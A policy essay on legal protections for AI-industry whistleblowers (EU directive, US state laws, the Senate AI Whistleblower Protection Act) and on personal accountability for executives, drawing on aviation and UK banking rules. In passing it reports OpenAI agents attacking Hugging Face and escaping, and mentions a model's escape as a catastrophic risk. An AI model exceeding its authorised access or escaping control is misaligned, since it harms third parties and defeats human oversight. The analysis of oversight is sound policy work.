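Illinois has a rule similar to New York's, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states. According to LawAI, Illinois's general whistleblower law protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Both states' rules apply to all employers and protect AI workers more broadly than California's frontier AI law does.

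### The European Union

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and took effect on 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may report directly to a public authority, and since November 2025 the AI Office has had an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. If someone who has reported a breach then suffers harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for a justified reason other than the report.

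The directive covers breaches of the law, not dangers in general, but it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and releasing a model with a known and unresolved pathogen risk might well violate that duty. If so, the directive would protect all three workers in Europe for a warning that section 1102.5 does not cover in California.

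National laws put the directive into effect, so protection depends partly on where an employee works. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but she would probably struggle to persuade a European court to protect her job in California.

### The Senate bill, clause by clause

Federal law has no general protection for whistleblowers in private companies. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

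The bill protects people who report an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition applies even when nobody has broken a law, and it requires no minimum number of deaths. The worker must reasonably believe that she is reporting such a failure.

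Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required workers to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after saying that she had too few officers. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and in 2010 it held that her warning qualified.

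The wording could still cause trouble for the testing engineer, because she has to report a failure to respond appropriately, not just a danger. If she warns the government while the company is still reviewing the result, the company's lawyers could argue that it has not yet failed to respond. She has a much stronger case once the company has approved the release.

The bill would protect the server engineer and the contractor equally, because it covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any role. It binds anyone who pays such a person for work, so it would protect an evaluator employed by METR against retaliation by METR. It probably wouldn't protect her if an AI company that had never paid her banned her from its offices.

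All three could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. They could also report to a supervisor, or to anyone at the company who they reasonably believed could investigate the problem or act on it. The bill does not mention journalists.

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, which would follow the aviation law's procedures and burden of proof. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year time limit, but that limit applies only to lawsuits, and she must complain to the department before she can sue. The aviation procedures allow 90 days for that complaint, so a worker who relied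 on the six-year limit could lose her claim. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer deadline for complaints into the bill.

An employee who wins must get her job back with the same seniority and receive twice her lost pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes shares. An engineer who earned $557,000 a year, including shares, and spent two years out of work would receive about $2.2 million in doubled pay if shares count, and roughly half that if they don't.

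The last clause bars employers from using any contract, policy or condition of employment to waive or alter these rights, including agreements that would force a worker into private arbitration before she could complain. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits such arbitration agreements.

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but can be blocked by a single senator. The original bill was still pending on 5 November,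 according to Legal 500.

If neither version passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the change may not hurt the bill because it has sponsors from both parties.

### Would a federal law override the state protections?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no clause on state law, so the protections in California, New York and Illinois would most likely continue alongside it. The broader federal proposals are riskier for whistleblowers because they would override some state AI laws.

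The FRONTIER Act would limit state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting but leave generally applicable state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 apply to employers in every industry, so they should remain in effect.

SB 53's protections are less secure because they apply only to AI developers. A company could argue that its duty to run an anonymous reporting channel is a form of incident reporting. That argument would be much weaker against the ban on retaliation, which regulates how a company treats its employees. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That may or may not include their whistleblower provisions.

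A federal law could also weaken whistleblower protection without mentioning it. If Congress cancelled California's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the server engineer could no longer report such a statement as a breach of SB 53. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so he would still be protected if a federal rule banned the same statement, but not if that rule were too narrow to cover it.

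Trahan's November outline would reduce this danger by preserving state laws that offer stronger protection. Industry groups would prefer a single national rule, but they have been losing in the states. Connecticut's governor, for instance, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026 after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a section on whistleblower protections. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress protected only warnings about risks of that size, it would extend SB 53's main weakness to the whole country.

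Anthropic's draft bill would override some state AI laws too, but it would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The underlying ideas, which Anthropic published in June, covered a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Employees of smaller developers would still depend on state law.

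The draft does have one advantage for the testing engineer, because the government could act on her warning. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict such a model by order, and the developer could then demand a quick hearing, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under either proposal, an insider's evidence could persuade officials to step in before a release.

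### Confidentiality agreements and shares

LawAI explains that a broad confidentiality agreement can silence employees even if no court would enforce it, because they cannot be sure of that in advance. It suggests that a law could either ban agreements that discourage whistleblowing, as the rules on financial markets do, or declare them unenforceable, which is less controversial. SB 53 takes the first approach for its covered employees, and the Senate bill takes the second.

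A company can exempt reports to the authorities from a confidentiality agreement in one sentence and keep the rest of the contract. Employers argue that they need these agreements to protect expensive research, and that adults should be free to decide what they sign. Those are good reasons to have the agreements, but not to apply them to what employees report to the authorities.

Protection for public criticism is less clear. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticizing the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill would clearly have helped him, because both protect reports made to authorities or within the company, and he wanted to speak publicly.

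The Senate bill would forbid a company to take a former employee's shares because she reported a danger. It less clearly forbids a company to threaten all departing staff with the loss of their shares before anyone has reported anything. Lawmakers could close this gap by forbidding companies to make vested equity depend on silence about safety. A company may sometimes have good reason to pay for silence, such as when settling a lawsuit, but it should not pay with shares the worker already earned.

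### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A whistleblower law that protected every disclosure would be easy to abuse. LawAI warns that a company could steal a rival's methods by hiring one of its engineers and calling whatever she revealed a safety disclosure. A public report about a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

Existing federal law only partly addresses this. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from lawsuits and prosecution when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The testing engineer suspects no violation, so she would not have this immunity if her report included trade secrets.

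The Senate bill may not solve the problem either, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The company could argue that she disclosed its trade secrets illegally and that the bill therefore did not protect her. A court might reject this argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the 2016 immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

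The engineer can also limit the risk herself by leaving the prompt and the answer out of her first report. She could state that the model gave usable help with a named type of pathogen in one of forty trials. Officials with the right expertise could then examine the full transcript on a secure system. This would protect the public better than sending the Attorney General all forty transcripts by ordinary email.

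SB 53 requires officials to consider security when they pass on a report, but it sets no technical standard for receiving or storing reports. LawAI recommends a designated government office or hotline with experience handling sensitive information. It says that protecting only reports sent there might ease companies' fears about their secrets. But if that office ignored a report, the employee would have no other protected way to make it.

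### Telling a journalist

Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill protects disclosures to the press. Companies can defend this choice by arguing that nobody can take back a published secret, and that a reporter may not understand which technical details are dangerous. An early story could also cause alarm about a problem the company was about to fix.

The case for protecting disclosures to the press is that officials sometimes do nothing, and in the engineer's case they may have no power to act. Publicity can succeed where a confidential complaint would not, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements. Federal employees already have some protection for speaking to reporters, as Chambers did when she gave her warning about the Park Police to *The Washington Post*.

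The EU's directive protects a worker who goes public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action on her report, usually within three months. She can also go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that she would suffer retaliation for reporting to the authorities, or that they are unlikely to deal with the problem.

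American lawmakers could adopt this rule with a condition that restricts the disclosure of hazardous information. The engineer could then tell a reporter that the company was releasing a model despite a failed pathogen test, but could not hand over the instructions the model had produced. A three-month wait is too long when a company plans to release a model next week, so most warnings of this kind would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger.

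### An office for AI whistleblowers

LawAI wants any federal law on AI whistleblowers to establish a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a dedicated office. Employees would know where to report, and the people reading their reports would understand them. Beri and Baker also suggest such an office and would add financial rewards.

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a small staff could handle the reports to the office. A sceptic could still object that so few companies don't justify a new office, and that the government already has too many reporting channels. The office would need enough independence to pursue a complaint about a company the administration favoured, and the engineer should remain free to go to Congress or a state attorney general.

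The Senate bill creates neither an office nor rewards. Existing reward programmes would help the engineer only if her company had also committed fraud. For example, if the company sold the model to a federal agency and falsely claimed that the model had passed the pathogen test, she could sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and receive a share of any money recovered. But her company has told the truth and broken no law, so she would receive nothing.

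## Can named people be made to answer for an AI company's safety decisions?

A law can easily require an AI company to name the people who answer for its safety decisions. American airlines and British banks have worked under such rules for about a decade. Showing that naming people improves their decisions is much harder, because regulators rarely punish anyone and most of the evidence comes from asking managers. American state laws require less than the EU's Code of Practice, which says AI developers should assign four kinds of responsibility for risk. Even under the Code, only the company faces a fine if something goes wrong.

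### A role, an explanation and a penalty

People use "accountability" to mean three things that do not always go together. Suppose the company from the pathogen example has launched its model, and a newspaper learns about the failed trial.

- A clear role means that approving the launch was the job of one person, say the head of product, and that everyone involved knew it.
- A duty to explain means that she must tell a regulator what she knew at the time and why she went ahead.
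- Personal liability means that the regulator can fine her, or ban her from similar jobs, if her answer is bad enough.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI explained a good deal as a company but did not name the person who had approved restarting the tests. A company can also fail in the opposite way, by dismissing a junior engineer for a decision that was never clearly hers.

### Aviation: whoever controls the money

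Part 5, the American rule on safety management systems, requires every airline to have an accountable executive who has final authority over its licensed operations and controls the money and staff they need. The executive remains ultimately responsible for the safety of those operations, no matter how much of the work she delegates. A head of safety with a small budget and no say over the flight schedule cannot hold the post, so it usually goes to the chief executive.

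The accountable executive must regularly review the airline's safety performance and order corrections where it falls short. She appoints managers who run the system day to day and report to her. If mechanics have been saying for months that they lack time for a check, she cannot reply that hiring is another department's responsibility.

The same test would disqualify many heads of safety at AI companies. Jan Leike complained that his safety team at OpenAI struggled to get enough computing power. The accountable executive would have been the person who allocated that computing power, not Leike. But Part 5 sets no personal penalty for the accountable executive, and the FAA normally acts against the airline.

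### Banking: a regulator approves the person

British banking rules add personal liability. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," it wrote. The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

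The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior post, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the board's risk committee. The regulator checks whether the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty as well as competence. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how all the posts relate to each other and makes it easier to spot a job that nobody has.

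The bank must make a senior manager responsible for each of several areas, including its culture, its use of outside suppliers and the effectiveness of its whistleblowing arrangements.

A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is under control and obeys the rules. If it breaks the rules, the regulator can penalise her personally, but must prove that she failed to take those steps. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but reversed this in 2016. She must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to hear about. This duty would matter a great deal in an AI company, where the regulator depends on insiders for most of what it knows.

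Banks also certify each year that staff in risky jobs below senior manager level are fit to do them. When a bank hires someone for a senior or certified post, it must ask their employers of the past six years for references that cover misconduct. These references are meant to stop people with bad records from moving quietly between firms.

The approval process seldom ends in a refusal. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, though some of the withdrawals may effectively have been rejections. It interviewed about 5% of candidates.

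### The head of Barclays and the anonymous letters

British banks must also appoint a whistleblowers' champion, a non-executive director who oversees the independence and effectiveness of the bank's whistleblowing procedures. The champion is responsible for making sure the bank does not punish people who use these procedures, but doesn't handle individual reports.

In 2016, members of Barclays' board received an anonymous letter criticising a senior employee the bank had recently hired. It also raised concerns about the role of Jes Staley, the chief executive, in that hiring. Staley tried to find out who had written the letter. Colleagues told him this was not appropriate, but he later asked the bank's security team to try again, and they did not identify the writer.

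In May 2018 two regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence in his response to a whistleblower. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000. The regulators did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. He earned several million pounds a year and could afford the penalties, so critics could fairly ask what a chief executive would have to do to a whistleblower to lose his post. But few regulators anywhere had fined the serving head of a major bank, and these two did not have to prove that he had harmed anyone.

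A later case, at the British bank TSB, is closer to an AI launch. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which promptly failed and left many people unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to check that the supplier building the system was ready. He had relied too heavily on the supplier's assurances that it was. An AI executive who approves a launch because the testing team's summary looks reassuring could be in a similar position.

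### What managers say about the regime

The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its evaluation. Among those that answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Supervisors increasingly wrote to banks to ask which senior manager would fix a particular problem. This costs the regulator nothing and may be the regime's most useful effect.

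Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The main problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution for that reason. The sample size matters less, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 tolerably well. The PRA also cited an independent survey of bank employees, in which the share who believed their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is better evidence because the employees were judging their bosses, but the set of banks in the survey changed over the period, and there was no comparison group.

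The evidence from interviews is more mixed. The FCA interviewed people at 15 banking firms for its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, about three years after the regime began. Senior managers could explain what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant and wanted more guidance. The FCA declined to write an exhaustive list of such steps. Some firms described an early culture of fear that had since largely faded. Many firms could not say what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

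*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports interviews with senior industry insiders eight years into the regime. Some said managers now took decisions more carefully and documented them better. Others complained of a "cover your back" mentality in which managers called in lawyers and avoided risk. Both groups may be describing the same behaviour, since a manager who writes down her reasons is also protecting herself. The earlier *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023) concluded that the regime was fit for purpose in principle but fell short in practice.

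None of these studies measured whether the regime had prevented bank failures or misconduct. They do suggest that it made responsibilities clearer.

### How often do regulators punish anyone?

UK financial regulators rarely hold named people to account. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the Financial Conduct Authority opened 34 investigations in that time and completed one successful enforcement action. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and the cases it had finished by then mostly concerned older rules. Banks must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers in about four and a half years, when there were some 7,850 senior posts.

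More recent figures are hard to compare. The law firm Ashurst found that the FCA opened cases against 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, of whom seven were senior managers, including three chief executives. But *Is the UK's FCA becoming a financial crime regulator* (Ward, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the FCA's new cases in 2025/26 were solely against individuals. Both may be true, because the FCA often investigates a manager together with their firm. Complex investigations still take several years, and an AI company would have replaced the model in question several times by then.

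Even a successful investigation may end without a penalty. The FCA closed 36 enforcement cases of all kinds in 2025/26 and took no further action in 16 of them, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026).

Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of punishment meant that the regime had failed. Few cases could mean either that a law prevents misconduct or that nobody enforces it. The threat of punishment would be even weaker in AI. If 15 developers had ten senior managers each, and a regulator investigated them at the rate the PRA did in the early years, it would open a case about once a decade. The regulator would have to tell managers in advance what it expected, because they would have too few cases to learn from.

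### Britain trims the paperwork

Britain is now simplifying the regime, and the government and regulators want to halve its burden. Most of the changes in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) took effect on 24 April 2026. They reduce the burden of references, criminal record checks and statements of responsibilities, among other things. Larger changes need an act of Parliament. Under the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms could fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Regulators' own rules would replace the detailed law on statements of responsibilities, and the government would remove the annual certification of less senior staff from the statute.

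Many firms told the government that the annual certificate had become a formality, though some had to assess thousands of people for it. Most of the 58 responses came from the industry, which is likely to favour less regulation. Still, few respondents asked the government to abolish the named senior managers or their personal duties, and it plans to keep both. A legislature that wanted a similar regime for AI could copy those two parts and leave out the certificates.

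Several firms also said personal accountability deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans, from taking senior jobs in Britain. This would be a serious drawback in AI, where many of the best-qualified people work in the United States. However, Hickman and Brener's interviewees reported little effect on recruitment overall.

### Four roles in the EU Code

The Code of Practice contains the closest thing to a Senior Managers Regime for AI. Measure 8.1, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, distinguishes four roles and asks signatories to define who is responsible, at every level of the company, for the risks of their most advanced models.

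A committee of the board or another suitable independent body oversees the company's whole process for managing risk. The executives who run the activities that create a risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own that risk. They may delegate parts of the job to the managers of particular products or research areas. These executives own the risk even though they want the launch most, because they can change or delay the model and could treat the risk as someone else's problem if someone else owned it.

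At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for support and monitoring, including carrying out risk assessments. This executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that could produce the risk. Someone such as the head of internal audit is responsible for assurance and tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate. Outside auditors may help where appropriate.

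The most valuable part of the measure is its ban on the executive in charge of monitoring also running research or product, which an inspector can check from an organisation chart. But that executive may still report to a chief executive who is impatient to launch, and may own as many shares as anyone else. Smaller companies do not have to separate the jobs. The company must tell the AI Office how it allocates responsibility, but the Code does not expressly require it to give names.

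Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these roles, in amounts appropriate to the risk. Including computing power is sensible because a safety team cannot test a large model properly without it. "Appropriate" is vague, but an inspector could ask how much the company promised the team, how much it delivered and who decided on the difference. Unlike the aviation rule, the Code gives the monitoring executive no control over the budget, so she depends on others for resources.

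### One contested launch under both systems

Suppose the testing team finds the pathogen result a week before the launch. The chief risk officer wants two more weeks of tests, and the head of product wants to launch on time.

| Question | EU Code | British banking model, if it covered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The executives who own the risk, probably including the head of product | The person whose statement of responsibilities includes approving launches |
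| Who can object? | The chief risk officer, who can take the matter to the board's committee | The chief risk officer, who may also have to tell the regulator |
| Who answers afterwards? | The company | The company and the person who approved the launch |

Under the Code, the company must conclude that the model's risks are acceptable before it goes on sale. The chief risk officer can argue that they aren't, but the Code doesn't give her a veto or require the board's committee to vote on each launch. If the company launches the model as the head of product wants and someone misuses it, the AI Office can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine the head of product.

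Under the banking model, a regulator would have approved both executives before they took their jobs. The chief risk officer would also have a duty to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know, which surely includes an unresolved pathogen result. That duty would strengthen her position, because she could truthfully tell the head of product that she had to report the result, and that might be enough to get her the two weeks.

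In the inspection described earlier, the launch committee saw only a summary in which the tester's manager had toned down the result. If the launch went ahead, the regulator would later ask the head of product what steps she had taken. She would have a good defence if she had asked to see the raw results of every failed trial and the manager had withheld this one. Her defence would be poor if she had cut the tests from 42 days to 15, never asked what the testers thought and signed based on a single page.

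It is hard to say what a reasonable executive would do in cases between these extremes. Bankers found the phrase unclear even though regulators had supervised them for decades. AI companies have no settled practice on how many failed trials out of forty should stop a launch. To apply this standard fairly, a regulator would first have to publish a short list of minimum steps, such as reading the dissenting opinions and recording a reply to each.

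### California and the White House ask for less

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe, in its published framework, the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own procedures, but it does not require the company to name anyone. A sentence such as "A committee of senior leaders reviews each model before release" might well be enough. A company that describes its practices more precisely takes a greater legal risk, because the framework is binding. If it writes that the chief risk officer must approve every launch and then launches a model without her approval, it has broken the law.

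Illinois will require the lead outside auditor to sign the yearly audit report, but METR's summary of the law mentions no similar requirement for an executive of the developer. The person who approved the launch might therefore not have to sign anything.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A board committee is useful if it has the time and expertise to challenge management. OpenAI already had one when its agents escaped. But a committee can also leave no individual responsible, as the parliamentary commission found in British banking. The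 accord would be stronger if each committee had to name the executive who reports to it on each launch.

### Does blame make people hide their mistakes?

The main objection to personal liability is that frightened people hide errors, so the company can't learn from them. Dobbe (2022) applies this argument to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "blame is the enemy of safety" and wanted investigators to study how the whole system produced an accident.

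One of Dobbe's examples is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An Uber test car hit her while driving itself, and the driver who was supposed to take over had been looking at her phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, driver oversight and safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company.

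In healthcare, *Sex, drugs and rock 'n' roll* (Wiig, Calderwood and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should sanction individual health workers only for serious wrongdoing, such as deliberate harm, reckless rule-breaking or working while drunk. The paper discusses Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor in Leicester whose six-year-old patient died of sepsis in 2011. She was on her first acute shift after maternity leave, covering for two absent doctors on six wards, and the hospital's computer system had failed. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and a court struck her off the medical register. The Court of Appeal reinstated her in 2018. The hospital took more than 70 actions to improve the care of sick children, which suggests that much had been wrong besides her own mistakes.

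The case also exposes a weakness in the proposal by Wiig and colleagues, who would still allow sanctions against someone who negligently causes harm. A jury had found Bawa-Garba grossly negligent. A rule that spares honest mistakes will not protect people if those applying it judge with hindsight and ignore the conditions in which the mistake was made.

A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents forbids employers to penalise staff for what they or their colleagues report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each airline must consult its staff representatives and then write internal rules for applying these principles. National authorities generally may not prosecute unintentional breaches that they learn about only from a report, though criminal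 law still applies.

A rule like this would protect an engineer who reports that she accidentally gave a test agent access to the internet. It might not protect a director who ignored three alerts about the agent to avoid delaying the launch. Dobbe adds advice from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wants companies to decide in advance who judges such cases and to keep the process separate from performance reviews. Staff should also be able to appeal. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would have had more reason to trust the outcome if the company had followed such a procedure.

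The objection from blame is strongest for people like the engineer, the test driver and the trainee doctor, who know things the company needs to hear but do not control staffing or deadlines. The objection is much weaker for the executive who decided how many doctors to put on the wards. She rarely makes mistakes that only she knows about, and her most important decisions are recorded in budgets and minutes.

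But executives can also hide problems. The banks' low number of misconduct notices could mean that their managers behave well, or that banks avoid formal discipline so they don't have to report it. A sensible AI law would therefore require senior people to explain every serious incident, and reserve personal penalties for recklessness, concealment and retaliation. This is more lenient than British banking law, which can punish a manager for failing to take reasonable steps. The lighter standard suits AI because nobody can yet say with confidence what all the reasonable steps are.

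### Scapegoats and scattered decisions

A company that has to name an accountable executive may choose someone without real authority. It could give the title to an ambitious vice-president, leave the real decisions to the founder, and dismiss the vice-president after an accident. The best protection is the aviation test, in which a regulator can ask the executive to show that she has delayed a launch or moved staff to safety work, and can reject the appointment if she lacked the power to do either.

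References could create another kind of scapegoat. Bankers' references cover six years, and Hickman and Brener's interviewees worried that negative ones could lead to lawsuits, a risk that pushes firms towards vague wording. If an AI researcher says she was fired for raising concerns, her reference could repeat an accusation like OpenAI's "significant breach of trust" to every future employer. A law that required such references would need to let her contest them before her employer sends them.

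It can also be hard to say who made a decision. No single person at OpenAI chose to let agents attack Hugging Face, and what staff had noticed in May did not reach the people in charge in July. A responsibilities map would have shown staff whose job it was to hear the warning, though they would still have had to pass it on. One person could also have been made responsible for the decision to restart the tests.

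People also change jobs quickly in AI companies. For example, the leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms. Some firms told the PRA that the regime had improved handovers between senior staff. An AI company could improve its own handovers by requiring each outgoing leader to list the unresolved concerns about every model still in use.

### Founders who control their boards

The Code relies on a board committee to oversee the executives, which works badly if one of them controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Sam Altman had no such control over OpenAI when its board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. That episode may make a committee hesitate to overrule him on a launch.

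An outside regulator matters most in companies like these. In banking, the regulator must approve the chairs of the board and its main committees, so a founder could not simply fill those posts with friends. The Code does not require outside approval for these posts.

Fines are a weak threat to founders because British regulators base them mainly on what a person earns from the job. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, takes a salary of $1 a year and owns shares worth many billions of dollars. A ban on approving launches would worry him more, but a regulator would need strong evidence to impose one on the head of one of the world's largest companies.

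### What lawmakers have proposed for AI

Proposals for AI companies have been more modest than the British regime. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer would also have had to sign a statement of compliance every year. An earlier version made a false statement perjury, but the legislature removed that provision after the industry objected. Britain has gone further with social media and search companies. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator can require such a company to name a senior manager, who can be prosecuted if the company withholds information and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

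Since 2002, chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A similar rule for AI would require an executive to certify before each launch that she has read the test results and the objections, and that the published summary is accurate. A yearly statement like the one in SB 1047 is less useful, because the model may have been on sale for months by the time she signs it. The pre-launch rule would not punish an executive who signed honestly if the model later caused harm. But if the summary left out the pathogen result, she could sign only if she was willing to lie or had avoided looking.
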